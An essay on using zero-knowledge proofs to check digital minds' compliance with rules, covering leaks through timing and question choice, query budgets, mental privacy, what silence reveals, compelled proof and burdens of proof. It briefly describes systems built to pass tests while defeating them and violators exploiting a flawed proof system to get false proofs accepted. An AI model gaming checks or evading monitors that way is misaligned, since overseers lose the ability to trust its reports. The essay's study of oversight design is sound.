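Limiting each answer to one number is not enough to protect the design of an object with a simple structure if an inspector can take a thousand measurements. One warhead test sends X-rays through an object and reports only the share of the radiation that gets through, so inspectors never see an image. In *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt (2026) simulated 1,030 such measurements from different positions, with 1 percent noise, and used them to reconstruct the internal layers of a ball with up to three shells, which resembles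 a simplified warhead. The reconstruction relied on knowing that the object was round and where its center was. The simulation also left out the foil of secret composition that the full method uses to disguise each measurement, so it does not show that the full method leaks information.

An inspector can also learn from things that are not part of any proof:

- **Failure.** If the mind can prove "at least 512" and sends nothing, the inspector may guess that the number is lower. How much anyone may infer from silence is a separate problem, because a mind can have other reasons for not answering.
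- **Timing.** The definition of zero knowledge covers the messages, but not the clock. If a mind needs two seconds to prove that it has no memories of a certain person and a minute when it has to exclude thousands of similar ones, the delay is informative. Answering at a fixed time prevents this, but every proof then takes as long as the slowest.
- **Size.** Longer computations often have longer proofs, as Sable's do. A mind might have to pad its proofs to hide how long it thought about something.
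- **The questions.** If an inspector asks one mind about bribery and nobody else, anyone who sees the list knows whom the inspector suspects.

Inspectors may want to keep their questions secret. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, notes that a developer who knows the details of a test can build a system that passes it and still defeats its purpose. Some tests also contain dangerous information, for example about biological weapons. But a zero-knowledge proof normally requires both sides to know the claim. Harack describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic in which several organizations inspected a piece of code together and then ran it on data that they kept secret from one another. The method uses confidential computing, in which special hardware shields a computation from outsiders. He thinks it is probably good enough for commercial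 AI models but would not rely on it for state secrets, because a major power might break it. A digital mind would also object to secret questions because it could not tell when its answers to several harmless ones would together identify its closest friend.

Zero knowledge also doesn't protect a mind from its host. Whoever runs the software that builds the proof can read the numbers in the mind's calculation, so a mind that runs on someone else's computer could keep its secrets from the inspector but not from the computer's operator. Fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, could in principle hide those numbers from the operator too, but it would require much more computation.

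### Rules for asking

A law could limit these leaks by restricting the questions, counting them or making the answers less exact.

Arms controllers have long used restricted questions. Glaser, Barak and Goldston describe one such method, the attribute approach, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Both sides agree on a few unclassified properties, and the equipment reports only "yes" or "no" for each. From 1996 to 2002, Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed a system that would confirm only that an item contained plutonium, that there was at least a certain amount of it, and that its mix of isotopes was within limits. The weakness of this approach is that the host knows exactly which deceptions the test will miss.

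Equipment can enforce such an agreement. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (2026), Kowitt, Moore and colleagues built a neutron counter from about 500 simple electronic parts, without digital chips or software. It discards every signal outside two time windows that the parties would set in treaty negotiations, and the inspector sees only the counts from those windows. The raw signal reaches only 15 of the parts, so the host can check each one for hidden functions. In the demonstration, the counts distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium. The counts could still reveal something about the object, so the design includes a uranium foil whose thickness only the host knows. Kowitt and colleagues leave open how to certify the detector, the cables and the power supply.

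A fixed list of questions would work particularly well for digital minds if it covered duties that nearly all of them fulfill. When 999 minds in 1,000 comply with a rule, a proof of compliance reveals only about 0.0014 bits, because the inspector already expected it, while each of the ten questions about the trusted colleague reveals a full bit. And if every mind has to prove the same things, being asked is no sign of suspicion. The worst leaks come from questions an inspector writes for one particular mind.

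A query budget limits how much inspectors can learn in total. After k yes-or-no answers, an inspector can distinguish at most 2^k possibilities, provided that silence and timing reveal nothing extra. The budget has to cover all inspectors together, because two who share their answers can split a search between them. It should count claims rather than rounds of a protocol, since repeating the coloring protocol a thousand times for the same claim reveals nothing new. With warheads it would have to count measurements as well, because each one may leak a little information through misalignment. Even a small budget can't protect a secret the inspector has already guessed, because one question is enough to confirm the guess.

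Adding noise to answers makes each one unreliable, and survey researchers have used a version of this technique since 1965 to ask embarrassing questions. Suppose each mind tells the truth with probability 3/4 and otherwise gives the opposite answer. If an inspector starts with a 50 percent estimate that a mind has broken a rule, a "yes" raises it only to 75 percent. But across 1,000 minds the random errors largely cancel, and the inspector can estimate the share of violators with a typical error of about three percentage points.

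The minds can prove that they added the noise honestly. Each mind commits to a secret number from 0 to 3, and the inspector then announces a number in the same range. If the sum is divisible by 4, the mind must give the false answer, and otherwise the true one. It then proves in zero knowledge that it followed this rule. The inspector does not know the mind's number, so it cannot tell which answers are false.

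Noise helps estimate how common violations are, but it would make a poor test of whether one mind complies. With these numbers, a violator would pass a quarter of the time, which is far too often for a sound proof. Repeating the question with fresh noise would expose the violator, but it would also remove the privacy that the noise provided. An inspector who has to judge individual minds must therefore rely on restricted questions and a budget.

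### Whether the demand itself intrudes

If a mind answers only standard questions and the inspector learns nothing beyond the claims, some people would conclude that its privacy is intact. Others would say that the inspector has already intruded on the mind's thoughts by making it account for them.

*Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) argues for focusing on what verification reveals beyond the claim being checked. It uses "verification dilemma" for the choice between revealing more than a claim requires and losing an opportunity by revealing nothing. Its opening example is TargetSmart, a political data company that showed a potential investor its source code and client information. According to TargetSmart's lawsuit, the investor was acting for TargetSmart's main competitor and passed the information on in breach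 of a nondisclosure agreement. Such agreements at best bring compensation after the damage, whereas a zero-knowledge proof would let the company prove its claims without disclosing its secrets. In the same way, people could prove that they are adults without giving their name or date of birth.

If inspection is harmful because it discloses more than necessary, these proofs remove most of the harm. But in Bamberger and colleagues' examples, the person asking for proof usually has a recognized reason, such as a lender who needs to know whether an applicant can repay. Limiting what the lender learns does not determine who may demand proof of what, and it may even lead to more demands. An employer who would be ashamed to read a worker's diary might see no harm in asking for a proof that it contains no complaints about the company.

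Lawyers disagree about which right protects mental privacy. *Formalizing Mental Privacy in LogiKEy* (Pasetto, Benzmüller and Markovich, 2026) describes two positions. The first treats mental privacy as part of the general right to privacy, which is control over who has access to personal information. That right has exceptions, and its scope varies. The second treats mental privacy as part of freedom of thought, which protects people from being coerced into revealing or adopting beliefs. Lawyers often call freedom of thought absolute, although in practice only some kinds of belief qualify for protection.

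Pasetto and colleagues translate the rights to mental privacy and freedom of thought into formal logic. Alice has mental privacy about a belief if some party, such as the company that holds her data, has a duty to ensure that she can keep others from knowing whether she has that belief. She has freedom of thought about a proposition if everyone else has a duty not to make it impossible for her to believe it, disbelieve it or suspend judgment. In this logic, force counts as a violation but persuasion does not.

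Under these definitions, a compulsory proof about a belief violates the right to keep that belief private, even if the proof is zero-knowledge. If Alice has to prove that she does not believe the government is corrupt, the inspector learns something she had a right to keep private, even if the proof reveals nothing else. If she also faces deletion for failing to prove it, her freedom of thought is in danger too. Whether the threat violates the formal duty depends on whether it makes it impossible for her to hold the belief or only penalizes her severely for holding it.

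Knowing a few of someone's beliefs can help change others, as the case study of Cerebra, a fictional virtual-reality platform, shows. Cerebra must not force Alice's opinion on whether climate change is acceptable. It reads from her brain signals that she thinks this year is warmer than last year, and that she would accept climate change if last year was also too cold. Cerebra then makes her believe that last year was too cold, and she draws the conclusion herself. Cerebra would pass a compliance check that looks only for force applied to the protected belief. An inspector could learn the same two facts about a digital mind from two zero-knowledge proofs.

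As an alternative, Bostrom and Shulman propose a digital inspector that would have full access to a computer, report whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memory of everything else. All parties could examine the inspector's source code in advance. It could judge matters that nobody knows how to write as a predicate, such as cruelty. The two views of privacy differ more sharply on this proposal. If only leaks to the outside world matter, the inspection is as private as a zero-knowledge proof of the same one-word report. But the inspector is another mind that has read the inspected mind's thoughts, even if it no longer remembers them, whereas a zero-knowledge proof can be checked without anyone looking at them. People who think this difference matters believe privacy depends on more than where information ends up.

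Rules about outward acts raise fewer of these difficulties, because a monitored mind can leave its thinking out of the proof. Even when the proof has to include the thinking, as under the independence rule for Ben's door code, a zero-knowledge proof can hide it, so the inspector still learns only about messages. A rule against a belief, a wish or a motive requires a claim about a thought, and the objection to having to answer at all seems much stronger in that case.

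This distinction works for humans partly because a human thought harms nobody until the person acts on it. Bostrom and Shulman argue that freedom of thought needs adapting for AIs with superhuman abilities, much as campaign finance laws may limit the free speech of billionaires. An AI might violate someone's privacy merely by thinking, if it builds an accurate model of their inner life from their public behavior. The best reason to demand proofs about inner states is to enforce a rule against abusing minds created within one's own, because such a rule protects a victim, unlike a rule against an unpopular opinion. However, nobody yet has a predicate for such abuse.

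## What may be inferred when a mind refuses to prove

A mind that objects to accounting for itself can refuse to send a proof. Apart from the refusal, the inspector then has no evidence of compliance or violation. How much the inspector can infer from the refusal depends mainly on how many compliant minds would have sent a proof in the same position.

### The unraveling argument

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently explained why silence can be damaging. Peppet (2011), in *Unraveling Privacy*, gives the standard example of a seller with a closed crate of oranges. The buyer knows that the crate holds at most 100 oranges but can count them only after delivery. The law punishes sellers for lying about the number but lets them stay silent. A seller with 100 oranges will say so, because a silent seller gets the price of a smaller crate. Buyers then know that a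 silent seller has at most 99, so a seller with 99 speaks up too. The same reasoning continues down to a seller with one orange. Economists call this process unraveling.

When a mind either complies with a rule or breaks it, unraveling takes only one step. If every compliant mind can prove its compliance without giving anything up, and gains by doing so, all of them will. The inspector can then conclude that any silent mind broke the rule.

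Digital minds satisfy some of the argument's assumptions better than human sellers do. Nobody needs to punish lies, because a sound proof system rejects false claims. The inspector also knows that the mind received the question. By contrast, Peppet notes that diners seemed unaware that restaurants had health reports, so they drew no conclusion when a restaurant didn't display one.

The other assumptions are much weaker:

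- **Proof is free.** At the prices in Solberg's test, proving everything a mind does on one GPU would cost about $3,000 a day. Peppet cites a study of used cars on eBay in which sellers readily posted photographs, which cost almost nothing, but disclosed less when disclosure cost more.
- **Every compliant mind can prove it.** Some compliant programs have no proof in a given theory, and others have one that nobody has found.
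- **A compliant mind has no other reason to stay silent.** It may fear what a series of proofs would reveal, or it may reject the demand on principle.

A mind that has no proof of compliance cannot prove that it has none. Peppet describes the same difficulty for a seller who doesn't know how many oranges are in the crate and cannot prove that he doesn't know. A mind also faces a logical obstacle, because proving in T that some statement has no proof in T would amount to proving T's consistency, which a consistent T cannot do. Even if the mind could prove that it has no proof, this would not show that the mind complies, because a mind that breaks the rule has no proof of compliance either.

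### How much silence reveals

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 minds comply, 100 do not, and no violator can prove compliance. If 95 percent of the compliant minds produce proofs, the other 45 are silent along with the 100 violators, so the probability that a silent mind is a violator is 100/145, or 69 percent. If only 40 percent of the compliant minds produce proofs, 540 of them are silent, and the probability falls to 100/640, or 16 percent. Silence is only weak evidence of a violation in this second case, because 10 percent of all the minds are violators to begin with.

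In general, if a share p of compliant minds produce proofs, silence multiplies the odds of a violation by 1/(1 − p). That is a factor of 20 when p is 95 percent and about 1.7 when it is 40 percent. The result also depends on how common violations were to begin with:

| Compliant minds that produce proofs | Silent minds that are violators, if 10% of all minds violate | Silent minds that are violators, if 1% of all minds violate |
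|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16% | 2% |
| 95% | 69% | 17% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

If one mind in ten is a violator, an inspector would still need p to be at least 99.4 percent to be 95 percent sure that a silent mind is a violator.

The inspector also has to use the right p, the share for similar minds facing the same question. For a rule about outgoing messages, p could be close to 1, because any mind can accept a monitor and the proof that a monitored mind complies is short. For a rule about motives or private thoughts, p might be close to 0. It also depends on training, which raised the share of proven answers from 60 to 96 percent in experiments by Amit and colleagues. If compliant minds differed that much, the probability of a violation given silence would be 22 percent at the lower share and 74 percent at the higher, even though the minds had behaved identically.

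Flaws in the proof system also weaken the inference. Suppose 60 of the 100 violators exploit a missing equation to get false proofs accepted. With p at 95 percent, the silent group consists of 40 violators and 45 compliant minds, so just over half of it is innocent. About 7 percent of the minds with accepted proofs are violators. These are probably the most capable violators, and an inspector who concentrated on silent minds would miss them.

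### What people do when disclosure is optional

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory test of unraveling. A sender with private information could disclose or withhold it, and a receiver then had to act knowing only what the sender had revealed. The researchers also asked both players what they believed about each other. Full unraveling did not occur. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, and those who expected receivers to be lenient withheld more. On average, the senders' expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses.

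An inspector of digital minds would seldom get such feedback, because it might never learn whether a silent mind had broken the rule. It could therefore be too trusting of silence, as the receivers were, but it could also be too suspicious. Extreme suspicion is correct in a game where disclosure is free and always possible. If only 40 percent of minds can produce proofs, an inspector that applied the same suspicion would be wrong about most of the silent ones.

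Peppet reviews evidence from real markets, where unraveling is often partial. Before a US law made nutrition labels compulsory, makers of low-fat salad dressings consistently used them and makers of fattier ones did not. Shoppers could tell that an unlabeled dressing was fatty, but not how fatty. The same ambiguity can arise when a mind refuses to prove how often it broke a rule, but not when it refuses to prove a yes-or-no claim of compliance.

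Another study looked at about 3,000 applicants to US colleges that did not require scores from the SAT, an admissions test. Applicants with the highest scores submitted them, but many in the middle did not. Women and African Americans were more likely to withhold reasonably good scores. The researchers suggested that these groups had developed an informal norm against a test they regarded as biased. If digital minds came to see compliance proofs as degrading, some with nothing to hide might also refuse to give them, and each refusal would make refusing slightly less suspicious for the others.

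### When optional proof becomes compulsory

Peppet thinks such norms will rarely hold when the information is valuable. His examples include an insurer that gave drivers up to 25 percent off if they let it monitor their driving. At first the discount rewards good drivers who volunteer. As more of them join, the insurer can assume that those who decline are worse than average and charge them more. This can push drivers to accept a monitor without anyone ordering them to. An executive of a company installing iris scanners in the Mexican city of León counted on this effect, saying that "opting out actually puts more of a flag on you".

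Privacy law has mostly tried to give people control over their information. Peppet argues that control does not protect them in this situation, because they can be pressured to disclose it. Zero-knowledge proofs increase that pressure by removing a good reason to refuse, which is that a proof would expose a mind's memories. More of the minds that comply will then prove it, and those that don't offer a proof will look worse.

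Some advocates of verification accept this conclusion and treat a refusal as a confession, provided that the method demonstrably reveals nothing the prover is entitled to keep secret and that both sides can audit it. If no suitable method exists yet, they treat unwillingness to help build one as the warning sign. They often cite FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 and had not adopted a cryptographic method that exchanges can use to show they hold their customers' money.

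Even if a proof reveals nothing beyond the claim it proves, refusing to give one is strong evidence of noncompliance only if nearly every compliant party could easily produce it. The collapse of one notorious exchange doesn't establish that, because we would also need to know what share of solvent exchanges published no proof. The argument that refusal implies guilt is also meant to apply to governments, companies and AI systems, but it exempts human beings on the ground that machines, unlike people, have no right to privacy. A digital mind is a machine that might have that right, so the argument assumes an answer to the question in dispute.

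Lawmakers could try to stop the unraveling. Peppet considers "don't ask", "don't tell" and "don't use" rules. A "don't ask" rule seldom works, because those with good answers volunteer them. A "don't tell" rule works better but prevents compliant minds from clearing themselves. He also mentions a proposal that US presidents keep diaries encrypted so that no one, including the president, could read them until the president's death. The public could then infer nothing from a president's failure to produce the diary. A mind could similarly arrange never to keep the data a proof would need, but it would have to do so before it knew whether the data would be favorable. A "don't use" rule would let the inspector ask for certain information but not act on it. Lawyers call this a ban on adverse inferences when it applies to silence.

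### The right to silence

Many legal systems limit what a court may conclude from a suspect's silence. According to Seidmann and Stein (2000), in *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent*, the law at the time was as follows:

| Situation | May the silence or refusal count against the person? |
|---|---|
| Refusing to testify at one's own criminal trial (US) | No |
| Silence under police questioning after a warning about the right to silence (US) | No |
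| Silence before arrest (US) | Yes |
| Silence in noncriminal proceedings (US) | Yes |
| Refusing a breath test for alcohol (US) | Yes |
| Silence under police questioning (England, Israel) | Yes, if the police gave a warning of this |

The European Court of Human Rights has similarly distinguished inference from force. It held in 1996 that a court may draw an adverse inference from silence, and soon afterward that forcing a defendant to testify violates the European Convention on Human Rights. *The Minimalist Privilege* argues that the US privilege against self-incrimination originally worked this way too. On this account, the privilege was meant to prohibit torture and compelled incrimination under oath, but a defendant's silence could still count as evidence.

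The philosopher Jeremy Bentham objected that a right to silence helps only the guilty, because innocent people want to speak. Seidmann and Stein agree that innocent suspects seldom use the right but argue that they benefit when guilty ones do. Suppose any suspect, innocent or guilty, could say "I was at home alone" with nothing to back it up. If silence carries no penalty, many guilty suspects prefer it, because a witness might expose a lie. The court can then believe most of those who tell the story. If the court treats silence as guilt, the guilty have more reason to tell the same story, so the court can no longer distinguish the two groups and will convict some innocent suspects.

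This benefit arises only when the other evidence is of medium strength, because guilty suspects are convicted on strong evidence whether or not they speak, and innocent suspects would not be convicted on weak evidence anyway. A suspect with a conclusive alibi also gains nothing. The right lets more guilty people go free, and Seidmann and Stein leave open whether the benefit justifies this. *The Effects of a Right to Silence* (Seidmann, 2005) presents a later formal model in which the right can reduce wrongful convictions without changing how many suspects confess, and reports that the best available data are consistent with this. Awkwardly, the theory makes silence strong evidence of guilt, which the court then has to ignore.

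For a digital mind, the theory treats proofs and explanations differently. A violator cannot imitate a compliant mind by sending a sound proof, so a right to withhold proofs would not make anyone else's proof more believable. Seidmann and Stein would limit the privilege to evidence that a suspect can shape. They would extend it to handwriting samples written at the police station, which US courts do not protect, because a guilty suspect can disguise their handwriting. A proof is more like a breath test, which a suspect cannot shape in this way.

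But "I comply, and I haven't been able to find a proof" is the kind of unsupported story they discuss. If an inspector punishes minds that give no explanation, every violator will give this one, and it will no longer help the minds for whom it is true. A right not to explain could keep the excuse believable, as long as violators who used it risked exposure. For instance, the inspector might rerun part of their past and find the violation.

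These arguments are about accuracy. They do not address the view that nobody should have to help build a case against themselves. Seidmann and Stein think this view cannot justify the right without a further argument for why it should outweigh the aims of criminal justice.

### When a court may force someone to act

Forcing a proof is different from drawing a conclusion from silence. The closest legal precedents concern suspects who refuse to unlock an encrypted phone or computer. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to compel people to testify against themselves, and an act can count as testimony. Scheffler, in *How a cryptographic definition of “knowledge” can help us*, gives the example of a plane ticket. Bringing it to court confirms that it exists, that you have it and that it is the right ticket. Since 1976, the foregone conclusion doctrine has allowed courts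 to compel such an act if the government already knows what the act would confirm.

State courts disagree about how the doctrine applies to passwords. The highest court in Massachusetts held that a suspect can be made to enter a password, while Indiana's held that a suspect cannot. New Jersey's ruled that a suspect can even be forced to reveal the password, but Pennsylvania's ruled that passwords are protected. The legal scholar Orin Kerr proposes in *Compelled Decryption and the Privilege Against Self-Incrimination* that a court may order a suspect to unlock a device if the government independently knows that the suspect knows the password.

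*Protecting Cryptography Against Compelled Self-Incrimination* (Scheffler and Varia, 2021) borrows a stricter test from cryptography. An act reveals nothing new if the government could have produced the result itself, much as a proof is zero-knowledge if a simulator could have faked the conversation. If a friend of yours has told the police that the ticket is in your desk drawer, they could fetch it themselves, so they may order you to bring it. By this standard, a court often cannot compel decryption. The paper also finds that many techniques that generally improve security leave their users more exposed to such orders.

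*Can the Government Compel Decryption?* (Cohen, Scheffler and Varia, 2022) starts instead from how the government would check the compelled act. It distinguishes two things that people implicitly assert when they obey an order, "I can do it" and "I did do it". To check that the suspect did it without relying on the suspect's honesty, the government must announce its test in advance, and the suspect may then do anything that passes. To establish that the suspect can do it, the government must describe one action that the suspect can perform and that would pass the test in every situation consistent with the evidence. A test for which the government can do this is "demonstrable".

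A demonstrable test may still be useless. For example, anyone can obey a government order to toss a coin and report heads or tails. A test is useful if the government can recover what it wanted from any action that passes. Some encryption software accepts a second password that opens harmless files, so if the test is only whether the device unlocks, the suspect may use either password. In one Massachusetts case, the court ordered the suspect not to enter a fake password, though it had no means of checking. Cohen and colleagues would allow that order only if the government could tell the real password from the fake one, for instance by knowing of a file that only the real one reveals.

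Suppose a court orders a digital mind to prove that it complies with a rule. The mind has obeyed the order if the proof checker accepts, so there is no doubt about whether it has obeyed. But the government must also show that the mind could pass in every situation the government's evidence leaves open. If one of those is a situation in which the mind broke the rule, soundness guarantees that the mind could not pass in it. Under this definition, a court could compel a proof of compliance only after the government had ruled out a violation, when it would no longer need the proof. Scheffler and Varia's test gives much the same result, because an inspector who doesn't know whether a mind complies could not have established its compliance alone.

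The government could instead demand something that every mind can do, guilty or innocent. Cohen and colleagues show that a court can compel someone to open a commitment if the government holds the commitment and knows that the person can open it. If the commitment can be opened in only one way, the government is certain to get the original data. So if a mind committed to a record of its messages every evening, a court could compel it to open yesterday's commitment. To protect the mind's privacy, the court might accept a zero-knowledge proof that the record contains the forbidden message or that it does not, whichever is true. It is a separate legal question whether such a proof counts as spoken testimony, which US courts cannot compel however much the government knows.

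The commitment has to exist before anyone demands a proof. Cohen and colleagues prove that the government cannot usefully compel someone to commit to a secret the government doesn't know, because the person could commit to a string of zeros instead. Cankaya's network taps would avoid this problem because the device on the cable hashes the traffic, rather than the mind.

### Compelling the prover's help

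Unlike a blood sample, which police can take from someone who does nothing, a proof always requires the prover to do its part, and an interactive proof requires it to keep answering. An inspector could seize a mind's computer and read its memory, but that search would expose everything the proof would have hidden.

However, the prover does not have to be the mind. Separate software, such as Solberg's, can build the proof for a finished run. The computer's operator could run this software without the mind's agreement, so a court could order the operator to do so. A right to refuse would protect a mind only if it also bound the operator. The right would also have to cover copies of the mind, since an inspector who held a copy could restart it until some version cooperated.

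Proving a claim about all runs of a program may require a proof that nobody has discovered yet. A court can order a witness to hand over an existing document, but it cannot know in advance that a mind can find a proof it has not yet found. Punishing failure would therefore punish some minds for lacking mathematical ability. An order to keep records, preserve the means to open commitments or let an expert examine the program is fairer, because any mind can obey it. The case for forcing a mind to do even this much is strongest when there is specific evidence against the mind and the inspector pays for the computation.

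### Who has to prove what

Lawmakers also have to decide what happens when neither side can prove its case. They could presume that a mind complies until an inspector proves otherwise, or that it doesn't until it sends a proof. Or they could presume compliance but shift the burden of proof to the mind once there is specific evidence against it, such as a credible complaint.

To compare these rules, suppose that among the same 1,000 minds, specific evidence turns up against half of the violators (50) and 1 percent of the compliant minds (9). On this evidence alone, a suspected mind has an 85 percent chance of being a violator, so an inspector who had to be 95 percent sure could not act against any of the 59.

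| Rule | Compliant minds penalized, if 95% can prove compliance | Compliant minds penalized, if 40% can | Violators who go free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presume compliance | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Presume violation | 45 | 540 | 0 |
| Shift the burden after specific evidence | fewer than 1 | about 5 | 50 |

Under the shifting rule, if a mind stays silent after specific evidence against it, the probability of a violation is 99 percent when most compliant minds can produce proofs, and still 90 percent when only 40 percent can. Most of the support for this inference comes from the initial evidence, so the result depends much less on how good compliant minds are at proving things. The figures assume that complaints do not mainly target minds that are bad at proving. A mind with an unusual design might both attract more suspicion and have more trouble finding a proof, which would make the rule harsher on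 it.

The shifting rule also lets half of the violators go free, which is too many for some dangers. If a single violation could kill thousands of people, a legislature might reasonably presume a violation and demand proof from everyone. Refusing to let a developer start an unproven mind may harm no existing mind, just as keeping an unproven medicine off the market doesn't harm the medicine. But presuming a violation by a mind that is already running penalizes someone who may have done nothing wrong.

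### Responding to a refusal

Penalties can also vary in severity, and an inspector who can't tell compliant minds from violators should consider how each response would affect the compliant ones.

A mind that is inspected loses its privacy. If the question is about a finished run, inspection can clear the mind completely, because the inspector can repeat the run and check what happened. If the question is about all runs, an inspector may find nothing wrong and still be unable to settle it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that reports one word and then forgets the rest, which would limit the loss of privacy.

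Restriction works best for rules about messages. An inspector can put a monitor on the mind's output, which reduces a compliant mind's freedom but leaves its messages unchanged. If a mind refuses to send a proof but accepts a monitor, the inspector has little reason to care why it refused. Monitors cannot enforce rules about private thoughts, so an inspector might limit the mind's memory or computing power instead. This could make it harder for the mind to create and mistreat other minds, but it would also impair the thinking of a mind that had never done so.

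If 40 percent of compliant minds can produce proofs, suspending every silent mind stops 5.4 compliant minds for each violator. Requiring specific evidence first lowers that figure to about 0.1. An hour's pause that leaves the mind's memory intact may do little damage, and it could be justified while an inspector looks into an urgent threat. But if a mind is suspended until it proves its compliance, and no such proof exists, it will never run again. A suspension therefore needs a fixed limit, after which the inspector must either produce evidence of a violation or let the mind continue under a monitor.
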